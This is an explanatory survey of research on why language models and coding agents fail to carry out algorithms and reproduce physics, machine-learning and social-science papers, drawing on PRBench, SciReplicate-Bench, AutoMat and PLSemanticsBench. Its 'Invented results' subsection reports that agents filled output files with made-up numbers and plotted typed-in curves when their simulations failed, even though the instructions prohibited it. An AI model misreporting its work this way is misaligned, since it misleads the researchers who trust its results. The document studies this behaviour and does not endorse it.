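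Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a short function in the programming language Lua that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, instead of listing every move themselves. Their accuracy was very high, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise figure, and they used fewer than 5,000 tokens. Listing the 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000 tokens.

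Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for this puzzle are well known and probably appear in the models' training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. They compare it to a student wanting to use software in an integration exam. This is a fair defence of their experiment, which tested whether models can carry out the steps themselves. But they also ask how a model that cannot carry out the steps reliably could be expected to write complex code. Their results and Lawsen's suggest an answer, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write the standard program for a puzzle that it could not reliably solve by working through the steps itself.

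Some of the original versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, were impossible to solve. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. The impossible versions had six or more pairs and a boat for three. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, which requires up to 200 correct moves. It had most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty for comparing different puzzles.

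### How small errors add up

Even a very low error rate can ruin a long procedure. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, it solves a puzzle with $n$ disks with probability

$$P = p^{\,2^n-1}$$

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
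| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 4% |

A model that makes one mistake in 10,000 moves solves the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks nine times out of ten but almost always fails with 15, even though it understands the procedure equally well in both cases. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and uses the same reasoning to explain why accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi can drop so sharply.

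The formula is too simple to describe real models well. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first mistake came at around move 100 because it got 1% of moves wrong, it should have solved only 73% of the five-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. A constant error rate would also put the first mistake at about the same move with ten disks as with 12, but the model got past move 100 with ten and sometimes failed before move 50 with 12.

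Raju and Netrapalli (2026) proposed a better formula in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They start from attention, which a model uses to pick out the relevant parts of the preceding text. On a long task with many similar tokens, the model also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. These small errors tend to point in the same direction, so they add up instead of cancelling out, and the model writes a wrong token once their sum crosses a threshold.

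The formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number $q$ of directions in which an error can plausibly go. For $q = 2$ it reduces to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ the length of the task. The following table compares it with independent errors, with both formulas set to give 50% at 200 moves.

| Moves | Independent errors | Raju and Netrapalli's formula, $q = 2$ |
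|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | more than 99.9% |
| 100 | 71% | 94% |
| 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | 25% | 16% |

Accuracy stays close to 100% for short tasks, then drops quickly as the number of moves grows. Someone who saw only the results for 50 and 400 moves might well conclude that the model's reasoning broke down in between.

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the models a rule that requires no planning. To find which disk to move at step $n$, the model writes $n$ in binary and looks for the last 1. Step 6 is 110 in binary, with its last 1 second from the right, so the second-smallest disk moves. They labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as it had in Shojaee and colleagues' experiment, and the formula fitted the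 results.

The fit supports the view that models make mistakes while following a procedure they understand, but it doesn't prove that attention is the cause. A version of the formula in which the errors partly cancel fitted about as well. Shojaee and colleagues tested a different source of randomness by switching off sampling in DeepSeek-R1, so that it always wrote the most likely next token. With eight disks, its success rate fell from 18% to zero. That rules out unlucky choices between tokens as the main cause of failure, but not errors inside the model that make the wrong token the most likely one.

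If the preceding text is a source of errors, removing it should help. One method in *LEAD* (2026) removes it by showing the model only the current position before each move. The errors should then be closer to independent, as in the simple formula, but a long puzzle would still require a very low error rate.

### Is the architecture to blame?

*Comprehension Without Competence* offers a more pessimistic explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked 9.11 above 9.9 and gave 0.21 as the result of 9.11 − 9.9, which is −0.79. Yet it worked through the same pair correctly when explaining the method.

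The paper attributes such failures to three aspects of how models are built and trained. A model's internal representation of a number blends the many contexts in which the number appears, so its representation of 9.11 partly reflects the use of 9.11 as a software version. The layers that compute new values can only approximate operations such as multiplication. Training a model to predict the next token does nothing to make it follow its own explanation when it carries out a procedure. The paper concludes that such models cannot carry out procedures reliably and that larger ones will have the same problem.

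A strong objection to the second step is that an approximate calculation can give an exact result if the model rounds it. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that this rounding happens when a model writes a token, because it has to choose a single digit and a small internal error disappears as long as the right digit is still the closest. That would explain why models can be perfect on short tasks and still fail on long ones.

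In two experiments by Raju and Netrapalli, instructions changed how models carried out calculations, which also counts against a complete separation between instructions and execution. Their formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they told it to follow one specified method, its errors fitted the formula. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, which labeled each digit with its place. This made Flash more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was with an ordinary prompt.

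Writing out intermediate steps matters for the same reason. *Comprehension Without Competence* cites a proof that a model of this type can, with enough intermediate steps, solve problems that it cannot solve in a single pass. The paper treats such steps as a workaround that leaves the limitation in place. Its analysis excludes tools and explicit reasoning aids, so its conclusion applies mainly to a model that has to answer immediately. With intermediate steps, it is too strong to call correct execution impossible, but the steps don't make execution reliable at every length, since reasoning models still failed at the Tower of Hanoi.

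A coding agent can avoid most of the problem by having a computer carry out the steps. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. It tested 101 models on 44 kinds of algorithmic task, including the Tower of Hanoi, using newly generated problems that models could not have memorised. It excluded any problem whose solution would exceed a model's output limit. Without tools, overall accuracy fell by about 17% for GPT-5, 16% for GPT-5-mini and 44% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three.

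Running code prevents slips in execution, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the code or its input. A computer running a correct program will list all 32,767 moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi without an error. But if the input file for a scattering calculation specifies a radius that is 22% too large, the computer will use that radius at every step.

### Which abilities the tests measure

The tests cover different parts of what people call knowing an algorithm, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

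| Test | Ability it mainly measures |
|---|---|
| Reid and Vempala, levels 1 and 2 | Carrying out the steps by hand |
| Reid and Vempala, level 3 | Stating the algorithm or writing the standard program |
| Reid and Vempala, levels 4 and 5 | Explaining the algorithm and reasoning about its mathematics |
| Mancoridis and colleagues, definitions | Stating, for concepts instead of algorithms |
| Mancoridis and colleagues, other tasks | Applying a concept to a new case |
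| Shojaee and colleagues, lists of moves | Carrying out the steps by hand |
| Lawsen, Lua function | Writing the standard program |
| *Comprehension Without Competence*, decimals | Stating, compared with carrying out by hand |

Mancoridis and colleagues' classifying, generating and editing tasks come closest to testing the fifth ability, fitting an algorithm to a new problem. But a haiku or a payoff table has to satisfy only one definition and the conditions in the prompt. The models did not have to reconcile definitions from two sources or work out which units a program requires.

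## What goes wrong when a model implements a method from a scientific paper?

To implement a method from a scientific paper, a programmer has to work out the paper's equations, units and definitions, turn them into a program, and fill in whatever the paper leaves out. Physicists at Peking University tested how well agents do this on 30 published papers from 11 branches of physics. They released the benchmark, *PRBench*, in March 2026.

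More than 20 research groups chose the papers. Each paper had to explain the key steps of its method well enough that a reader would not need other works. It also had to contain enough results to check, typically five to ten figures or tables, and require at most a few hours of computing. One expert then reproduced the results, and a second verified the reproduction. The first expert's program and output became the reference implementation.

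The agents received the full paper and instructions on which results to produce. They had to write the algorithms from scratch and run them within a time limit of between 13 minutes and six hours, depending on the paper. A separate agent then compared their work with the reference and gave four scores, which PRBench combines as

$$S = 0.05\,M + 0.30\,C + 0.60\,D + 0.05\,T$$

Here $M$ is for identifying the right formulas and algorithms, $C$ for code that implements them faithfully, $D$ for numbers that match the reference, and $T$ for delivering all the required files. An agent that identified the right formulas and algorithms in every paper and delivered every file, but got all its code and numbers wrong, would score 10%.

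| Harness and model | Method | Code | Data | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 78% | 43% | 21% | 92% | 34% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 36% | 16% | 90% | 28.5% |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.5 | 62% | 22% | 11% | 81% | 21% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V3.2 | 63% | 19% | 9% | 84% | 18.5% |
| OpenCode, Minimax 2.7 | 56% | 16% | 10% | 86% | 18% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 51% | 19% | 11% | 67% | 18% |

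Each agent tried every paper three times. A run counted as a success only if all four scores were above 90%, and no agent achieved this for any paper. This standard is strict, and a failed run could still have some correct numbers. But even the best agent, which understood most of the methods, had an average data score of only 21%, and that score gives credit for partial matches.

### Small mistakes in formulas

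The most widespread problem in PRBench was small mistakes in turning formulas into code. Agents described the equation correctly in their written analysis, then got a sign, a constant factor or an index wrong in the program.

In one task, the agent had to calculate a material's susceptibility, which measures how strongly the material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. The calculation combines several contributions, some of them complex numbers, which have a size and a direction. The agent left out one factor of $i$, the square root of −1, so one contribution pointed 90 degrees away from the correct direction. The rest of the program was correct, but every susceptibility value came out as "not a number", the computer's marker for an undefined result.

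Another agent had to reconstruct a laser pulse lasting femtoseconds (1 fs = $10^{-15}$ seconds). Physicists can describe a pulse by its strength at each moment or by the frequencies it contains, and a Fourier transform converts one description into the other. Standard software for this lists eight points in time in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, −4, −3, −2, −1. The function fftshift swaps the two halves of the list to give −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, with time zero in the middle.

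The agent left out an fftshift, which would have put the Fourier transform's output in chronological order, and the centre of the pulse moved from time zero to −500 fs. Without the fftshift, the value for time zero comes first in the list, and the program assigns it to the earliest time. The task asked for the pulse's intensity in a window around time zero, where the agent's program found almost none. The agent had also overestimated two parameters for the pulse's chirp, the rate at which its frequency changes, by factors of 20 and 62.

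A third task was to simulate a strong laser pulling electrons out of atoms. The agent described the electrons' paths correctly but reversed the condition that determines which electrons can escape. The simulation therefore left out the main ways atoms lose electrons.

A programmer who saw a pulse of zero intensity would probably suspect a mistake, but a reversed condition is harder to notice because the simulation still produces electrons and plots. PRBench's physicists observed that such mistakes are often silent. Even when the output was clearly wrong or missing, the agents almost never worked backwards to find the cause. In one task on electromagnetic fields, the scripts ran without an error message but produced no output.

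### Simpler methods and misread symbols

Some agents implemented a different method from the one in the paper. One paper used the Skyrme-Hartree-Fock equations to calculate the structure of a nucleus. Each proton and neutron moves in a field that all the others create, so the field and the particles' positions depend on each other. Physicists guess the field, calculate how the particles arrange themselves in it, work out the new field from that arrangement, and repeat until the field stops changing.

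The agent skipped this loop and calculated the motion of a single particle in a fixed field. The total binding energy and the radius of the nucleus were still reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 MeV, 12 to 28 times the permitted error of 0.5 MeV. Checking only the radius and binding energy would have been misleading, because they depend much less on the part the agent left out.

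Even an agent that includes such a loop can get the wrong answer. Some of PRBench's agents chose a bad starting point or step size, and their calculations settled on a solution that was mathematically stable but physically wrong. The numbers had stopped changing, as they would at the correct solution, so this didn't reveal the error. The same problem can occur in a simpler calculation. One way to find a number whose square is 2 is to start with a guess $x$ and repeatedly replace it with the average of $x$ and $2/x$. Starting from 1 gives results that approach 1.414, but starting from −1 gives results that approach −1.414. Both numbers solve the equation, but only the positive one can be the length of a square's diagonal.

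Misread symbols caused other errors. One paper was about lattice QCD, which calculates the force between quarks by dividing space and time into a grid. The paper's equations contained the quark mass, but the agent replaced them with a version common in modern software that uses the hopping parameter $\kappa$ instead. This parameter controls how strongly the calculation links neighbouring grid points.

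That replacement could have worked, but the agent then misread the letter $k$ in the paper as $\kappa$, confusing two unrelated quantities. The paper used $k$ for the string tension, the energy needed to pull two quarks apart by a given distance, which physicists now usually write as $\sigma$. A student could make a similar mistake by confusing $k$ for the stiffness of a spring with $k$ for Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. Each meaning of $k$ is correct in some books, as is each radius formula in the zirconium calculation.

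### Invented results

In several tasks, agents put invented numbers into the output files when their programs crashed, ran too slowly or failed to converge on an answer. One of these tasks used the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), a method for calculating the behaviour of long chains of quantum particles, such as tiny magnets. Each added magnet doubles the number of possible states, so a chain of 50 has about $10^{15}$. DMRG builds the chain up in stages, keeping only the most important states, then sweeps back and forth along it to improve the selection.

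The agent's program appeared to contain all of these steps, but the part that should have done the sweeping only repeated the building stage. The scripts for the figures didn't use the simulation's results. They drew smoothly falling curves from a formula, using decay rates the agent had typed in. In several important figures, the values were wrong by orders of magnitude.

Some agents in PRBench invented results, although the instructions explicitly prohibited it. PRBench suggests that agents gradually drift away from early instructions during a long run, but it didn't test this plausible explanation. The demand for complete files in a fixed format may also have encouraged agents to produce something for every file. Anyone who checks only that the files exist and have the right columns will miss the invented results. PRBench doesn't count how often each kind of error occurred, so the share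 of invented results is unknown.

### Machine-learning papers

*SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in machine learning, although so much of that field's code is public that it should suit language models better than nuclear physics. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 36 papers on language processing from 2024. For each task, the model had to write one function in the code released with the paper. It received the paper's description of the algorithm and a definition of the function's inputs and outputs, and it could search the paper, the works it cites and the rest of the code.

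Xiang and colleagues scored comprehension and working code separately. To measure comprehension, they had the model add a comment to each step of its program. GPT-4o matched these comments with the steps of a reference solution. They also checked whether information passed between the steps in the same way. The score is the share of the reference that the model matched, with more weight for complicated steps. To test whether the code worked, they ran the function on ten test cases and counted it as correct only if all ten results agreed with the reference.

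| Model, with both search tools | Comprehension | Functions that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 22% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 81% | 16% |

The two scores are on different scales, because comprehension earns partial credit and a function either works or doesn't. A model could understand nine steps out of ten and still fail every task. Comparing the models with each other is more informative. They hardly differed in comprehension, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more than twice as many working functions as o3-mini at high effort. Of all eight configurations, o3-mini at high effort had the highest comprehension score and the lowest share of working functions.

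One reason is that the o3-mini configurations rarely looked at the existing software. They opened its files 25 times on average over the whole benchmark, compared with 210 times for the other models. A new function has to work with the code around it, and a model can't work out details such as variable names by reasoning about the algorithm. On average, about a quarter of the functions still failed with what Xiang and colleagues call syntax errors, mostly because the models used parts of the existing software incorrectly.

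*ResearchCodeBench* (Hua, Hua and colleagues, 2025) has shorter tasks. It takes 212 coding challenges from 20 machine-learning papers from 2024 and 2025 and tests the models' answers by running them. The reference answers total 1,449 lines, or about seven per challenge, according to the *researchcodebench* page from Harbor, which packages the tasks for agents.

Hua and colleagues report that the best of the 32 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, had a success rate of 37.3%, followed by OpenAI's o3 with 32.3% and o4-mini with 30.8%. These percentages give longer answers more weight, so they are closer to the share of the code that a model got right than to the share of challenges it solved. The models in both benchmarks are from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what models from late 2026 would achieve. The scores show that the gap in PRBench also occurs outside physics and in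 shorter programs.

### How much do papers leave out?

A model can't be expected to reproduce a calculation if the paper omits an essential detail. To test how much this matters, Xiang and colleagues compared each paper with its software and listed everything that was missing or inconsistent, such as the algorithm's settings, how the data were split, or a safeguard against dividing by zero. They then gave these lists to three models.

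When Xiang and colleagues supplied the information missing from the papers, DeepSeek-V3's share of working functions rose from 22% to 47%, so the omissions accounted for about a third of its failures. GPT-4o-mini improved only from 17% to 22%, and o3-mini at low effort from 18% to 22%. Even DeepSeek-V3 still failed at more than half of the tasks with this information.

In social science, gaps in the papers seem to matter more. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce 48 papers in economics and political science that other researchers had already confirmed to be reproducible. A model first extracted a description of each paper's methods, leaving out the results. The agents received this description, the original data and empty tables to fill in, but not the paper or its code.

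The most common type of result was the regression coefficient, which estimates how much one quantity changes with another, such as income with years of schooling. GPT-5.4, in the OpenCode harness, produced 86% of the coefficients. Of those, 91% had the right sign, and more than 80% were within 1.96 standard errors of the published value, the usual margin of statistical uncertainty. The weakest agent got the sign right for 75% of the coefficients it produced. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time.

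Kohler and colleagues had another model trace the discrepancies to their causes, and it attributed the largest share to papers that described their own code incompletely or wrongly. In one case, the data coded Democrats as 200, which the paper did not mention. GPT-5.4 assumed the right number, but Claude Opus 4.6 assumed 100. The attributions are only a rough guide, since people who audited 49 of them confirmed 33 and were unsure about 10.

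The example also makes it harder to tell whether the paper or the agent caused a failure. A better agent may work out what a paper omits by guessing well or looking more closely at the data. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode read files far more often than the other agents and used many more tokens.

Results in materials science are less favourable. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoMat, a benchmark of 85 claims from ten papers. The agents had to reproduce the claims without seeing the procedures supplied by the papers' original researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, reproducing 53% of the claims fully or mostly, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4.

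Some claims required agents to work out the procedure from the paper, using generally available tools. Every agent except the one with Opus 4.6 had a success rate near zero on these claims. For claims that came with the researchers' own code, trained models or data, success rates were between 37% and 71%. The two groups contain different claims, so the availability of code may not explain the whole difference. But a further test also suggests that working out the procedure is difficult. A model that could read everything but run nothing usually understood the claim and the expected result, but it often missed settings it would have needed to run the calculation.

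Incomplete papers are a less convincing explanation for the results in PRBench. The physicists who chose its papers excluded any that omitted essential steps, and experts reproduced all 30 that remained. The physicists acknowledge that papers often leave details such as starting values and stopping rules partly open, and specialists may have filled these in from experience without noticing. Such gaps could explain why some calculations converged to the wrong solution, but not why the agent reversed a condition or left out a factor of $i$ in an equation it had described correctly.

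### Time limits and missing checks

Some of PRBench's agents did run out of time or memory. In the DMRG task, they often stored a full table of numbers with a row and a column for every state of the chain. A chain of 16 magnets has $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ states, so at eight bytes per number, the table would need 34 gigabytes of memory, while PRBench allowed between two and eight. An expert would avoid the problem by storing only the nonzero numbers, or by never building the table.

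Higher limits would have helped in such cases and might have prevented some of the invented results, since agents sometimes made up results when a simulation was too slow. But choosing a method that fits the available computer is part of scientific programming, and the experts' programs could finish within a few hours. Higher limits also wouldn't fix errors such as a missing fftshift, which doesn't slow a program down.

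A more serious objection is that PRBench did not require agents to check their work before submitting it. They could have tested their programs on simple cases with known answers, but they rarely did. A harness that required such tests might have raised scores. The choice of harness did matter, since GPT-5.3-Codex scored 34% in Codex and 28.5% in OpenCode.

AutoMat compared the general-purpose Claude Code with a custom harness that made the agent plan first, then prepare the software, run the calculation and assess the result. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two harnesses tied on 45% of the claims, and each did better on about half of the rest. The structured agent was overconfident about its results in 11% of runs, compared with 20% for Claude Code, but it had more trouble getting calculations to run. This suggests that imposing an order of work is not enough, although a harness with specific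 scientific tests might do better.

A check also has to be independent of the mistake it is meant to catch. In *FrontierPhysics*, You, Ke and colleagues (2026) gave agents 56 research projects without a paper to follow. They examined all 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra and found a lack of rigorous reasoning in 48% of the failed runs. One typical form was a circular check, in which the agent tested its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. For example, an agent that misreads $k$ as $\kappa$ could write a second program to confirm the first, and both would agree if it misread the letter both times.

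Graders can also be wrong. The same physicists found that nine of the 168 runs were marked as failures although the agent's work deserved to pass. PRBench used an agent as its grader, so some of its scores are probably too low or too high. A data score of 21% would still be low after correcting for errors on this scale.

### Why established software helps

Agents do much better in some studies. In Huang's reproduction of 111 papers with Quantum ESPRESSO, agents came within 5% of the published value for about three quarters of the numerical claims. Better models or more time are unlikely to be the main reason for the better results, because the agents used a model about as old as GPT-5.3-Codex and had only a few hours per paper. The agents could choose which claims to attempt, which explains part of the difference.

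The most important difference is probably that Quantum ESPRESSO already contains the algorithms. Like the Skyrme-Hartree-Fock method, it adjusts a field and the particles in it until they are consistent with each other, and an agent that uses the software can't leave this loop out. The developers have already put the factors of $i$ in the right places and the Fourier transforms in the right order, and many users have had the chance to find mistakes. The program also reports when a calculation hasn't converged. The agent still has to describe the crystal and choose suitable settings, but it has far fewer chances to make a small mistake that invalidates the result.

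The same reasoning may explain some of the good results in social science. Kohler and colleagues' agents wrote their own analysis code, but Python libraries can perform the regressions. Much of the agents' remaining work was selecting the right data and specifying the right regression, and a missing code for Democrats caused problems there.

However, models can fail to reproduce a paper even when they have established software. In *PaperBenchX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 93 papers to reproduce, together with the specialist software for each. The agents had between four and 72 hours per paper. Only results from rerunning their programs from scratch counted, which made it harder to pass off typed-in results as a simulation. GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 59% of the available points, but it fully reproduced only 13 papers (14%), scoring above 90% on each.

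The gap between scores for method and results also persisted. GPT-6 Astra scored 73% for setting up the scientific model, 69% for running it and 53% for showing that the results supported the paper's claim. In one task, it had to simulate a device that guides light from an optical fibre into a chip. It received full marks for running the simulation but only 42% for the final results.

The ten models averaged 84% in computational materials science, the field in which Huang's agents had worked, but 34% on radio-frequency filters and related surfaces. A likely reason is that the software for simulating filters leaves more work to its user. To simulate a crystal, an agent mainly has to list the atoms in one repeating unit and choose some numerical settings. To simulate a filter, it has to build the whole shape, decide where signals enter and leave, and specify what happens at the edges. Wu and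 colleagues found mistakes of this sort, including wrong entry points for signals and wrong parameters, in simulations that ran without trouble.

Writing numerically correct code is no longer the main obstacle for the best models on at least some tasks. In *GPUPhysBench* (2026), a test of physics simulations for graphics processors, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote correct programs for all 50 tasks on the first attempt. But the same two models fully reproduced only 8% and 10% of the papers in PaperBenchX, where they had to decide from a paper what to simulate and show that the result supported the paper's claim.

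## Why do models fall back on the familiar version of a method?

The leading explanation is that training makes the common version of a method the most likely output. Models learn to predict the next token, so if nearly all texts that resemble a request continue with the same formula or program, a model will tend to produce it too. If the request differs slightly from those texts, the model may still produce the common version unless something makes the difference prominent. The PRBench agent that misread $k$ as $\kappa$ fits this explanation, because it had just replaced the paper's equations with a version common in modern software.

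A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the idea. Suppose that 99 out of 100 texts resembling a request call for the common version $C$ of a method, and one calls for a variant $V$. The request contains a word that points to the variant. By Bayes' rule, the odds are then

$$\frac{P(C \mid \text{word})}{P(V \mid \text{word})} = \frac{P(C)}{P(V)} \times \frac{P(\text{word} \mid C)}{P(\text{word} \mid V)}$$

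If the word is 20 times as frequent in texts that call for the variant, the odds are still 99 to 20 in favour of the common version, a probability of 83%. If the word is instead 1,000 times as frequent in those texts, the probability of the common version drops to 9%. Models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but it shows how a model could take a change into account and still give the familiar answer.

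### The 2024 tests with altered conditions

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) changed one of the usual conditions in each of 11 tasks. The general method for each task stayed the same, so a model that had learned it should have done about equally well on both versions.

One task was to add two-digit numbers. People normally write numbers in base 10, with the digits 0 to 9, but adding and carrying work the same way in base 9, with the digits 0 to 8. To add 27 and 62 in base 9, you start on the right, where 7 and 2 make nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 also make nine, so you write 0 and carry 1 again, and the answer is 100. Someone who adds in base 10 out of habit would write 89, which isn't a valid number in base 9.

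GPT-4 had to reason step by step in these tests. To check that it understood each base, Wu and colleagues also asked it for the number that follows a given one. In base 9, for example, 30 follows 28.

| Base | Naming the next number | Adding, no examples | Adding, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 60% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90% | 39% | 88% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91% | 57% | 87% |
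| 16 | 100% | 74% | 89% |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9, but it got most of the additions wrong. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. This is consistent with a model's accuracy depending on how often a version of the task appeared in its training data. Worked examples closed most of the gap, so GPT-4 could add in base 9 but didn't do it reliably from a description alone.

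The researchers made a similar change to Python. Python numbers the items in a list from 0, so `x[1]` is the second item, while other languages, such as MATLAB and R, start from 1. When GPT-4 had to assume that Python also starts from 1, its accuracy at predicting the output of short programs fell from 74% to 25%.

When GPT-4 wrote programs for this altered Python, its success rate over 164 problems fell from 87% to 68%. That drop understates the effect because many programs work under either numbering, such as those that never pick out an item by its number. On the 53 problems where the ordinary solution would fail, the success rate fell from 83% to 41%.

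On most of the altered tasks, the models did better than chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have some general skill but also rely on procedures that work only under the usual conditions. They add that some altered tasks may simply be harder, since sums in base 9, for example, have more digits on average. They expect that people could adapt given enough time, but they didn't test this. MIT News' *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* reported the results in July 2024 and drew a stronger conclusion, that the models lacked a general ability to add.

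### When "+" means subtraction

A later test came closer to separating unfamiliar rules from rules that contradict what a model has learned. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, presented PLSemanticsBench, in which models have to work out what a program does from a list of formal rules. They tested four hypotheses:

1. Models can combine many rules to predict the final values of a program's variables.
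2. Models can choose the right rules for a calculation during which no variable changes.
3. Models can follow the rules through an entire run, listing every rule and every intermediate value.
4. Models still follow the rules when the rules give symbols new meanings.

The programs are in a small language based on C. One of its rules defines addition:

$$\frac{v_3 = v_1 + v_2}{\langle v_1 + v_2,\ \sigma \rangle \to v_3}$$

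The lower line describes a step in running the program. When the computer reaches two numbers with a "+" between them, it replaces them with $v_3$. The upper line defines $v_3$, here as the sum of the two numbers. The symbol $\sigma$ stands for the current values of the variables.

In the altered version, "+" and "−" swap meanings, so the upper line becomes $v_3 = v_1 - v_2$, and the instruction `x = (7 + 3)` stores 4 instead of 10. Other pairs of symbols, such as "<" and ">", swap meanings too. For example, a program might set `n` to 1 and add 1 to it as long as `n < 5`. Under the usual rules, `n` ends at 5, so a model that relies on the usual meanings will answer 5. Under the altered rules, `n < 5` means that `n` is greater than 5, so the loop never starts and `n` stays at 1.

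In another version, the researchers replaced the symbols with letters from the rarely used Caucasian Albanian script and defined the letters in the rules. The program still does the same thing as the original, but nobody could tell what it does without reading the rules. Both versions are unfamiliar, but only the swapped symbols have a usual meaning that leads to a wrong answer.

The table shows how often models predicted the final values correctly for short programs written by people.

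| Model | Usual symbols | Swapped symbols | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| DS-Qwen 32B | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning step by step | 65% | 3% | 27% |

This is strong evidence that models fall back on the familiar version of a method. DS-Qwen 32B got 77% right when it had to look up every symbol, but only 3% when it could rely on meanings it already knew. The swapped programs do different calculations from the originals, so they could be harder, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98%, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain the large drops.

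Scores also depended on the notation used for the rules. The researchers used two notations. The one in the table breaks a program into very small steps, while the other, called K, has fewer and broader rules. With swapped symbols, QwQ 32B scored 7% with the small-step notation and 71% with K. The programs and the swap were the same, so a model may follow a change in one notation but miss it in another.

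The results for the other hypotheses were mixed. Most reasoning models predicted the final values well on short programs with the usual symbols, and the rules usually helped them, by up to 16 percentage points. Swapping the symbols lowered o3-mini's accuracy at choosing the right rules in K from 93% to 65%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's only from 99% to 98%.

Only four of the 11 models ever listed every step of a run correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so for at most 35% of programs. Swapping the symbols did not lower its score on this task, so its failures look more like the accumulated errors seen in the Tower of Hanoi than a return to the symbols' familiar meanings.

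Gemini 2.5 Pro did struggle with swapped symbols in much larger programs, typically about 800 lines long, produced by a fuzzer (software that generates random programs for testing). Under the small-step rules, its accuracy fell from 69% to 39% with swapped symbols and to 47% with new ones. Most of the drop with swapped symbols therefore came from having to apply unfamiliar rules, and the rest from the conflict with the symbols' usual meanings.

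### Small changes to easy problems

Changes that don't involve formal rules can also have this effect. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, April 2025) presents RoR-Bench, a set of simple puzzles in Chinese, each paired with a slightly altered version. In one problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after $300/130 \approx 2.3$ hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

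The people who wrote the altered versions had to change as few words as possible while making the original solution useless. They could not change only the numbers, because models handle that well. Each altered problem also had to have only one reasonable answer, and a second person checked it.

On the 158 pairs of text problems, scores fell by 52 percentage points on average. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 86% to 23% and OpenAI's o1 from 86% to 30%. Long reasoning made little difference on the altered problems, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% with it and 27% without.

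A model could reasonably give the original answer if it assumes the altered problem contains a mistake. Someone who asks when two cars will meet presumably thinks they will, so "opposite directions" might be a slip. Yan and colleagues therefore told the models that the problems were correct and should be taken literally, but scores on the altered problems rose by only about five points. Models may have learned to correct apparent mistakes so thoroughly that one instruction doesn't stop them, but the small gain makes it hard to attribute the whole drop in scores to deliberate correction.

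The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%. Models sometimes became too strict about wording, for example questioning the definition of "fairness" instead of answering whether a game was fair.

The researchers then tried adding solved examples, and reported the average gains for nine models.

| Added to the prompt | Gain on altered problems |
|---|---|
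| The original problem with its solution | 5 points |
| The original problem with its solution, and the instruction to take the text literally | 13 points |
| One other altered problem with its solution | 4 points |
| Five other altered problems with their solutions | 10 points |

Even with the best of these additions, o1 scored 49% on the altered problems, compared with 86% on the originals. Showing the original next to the altered version helped surprisingly little on its own, even though it should make the difference easy to spot.

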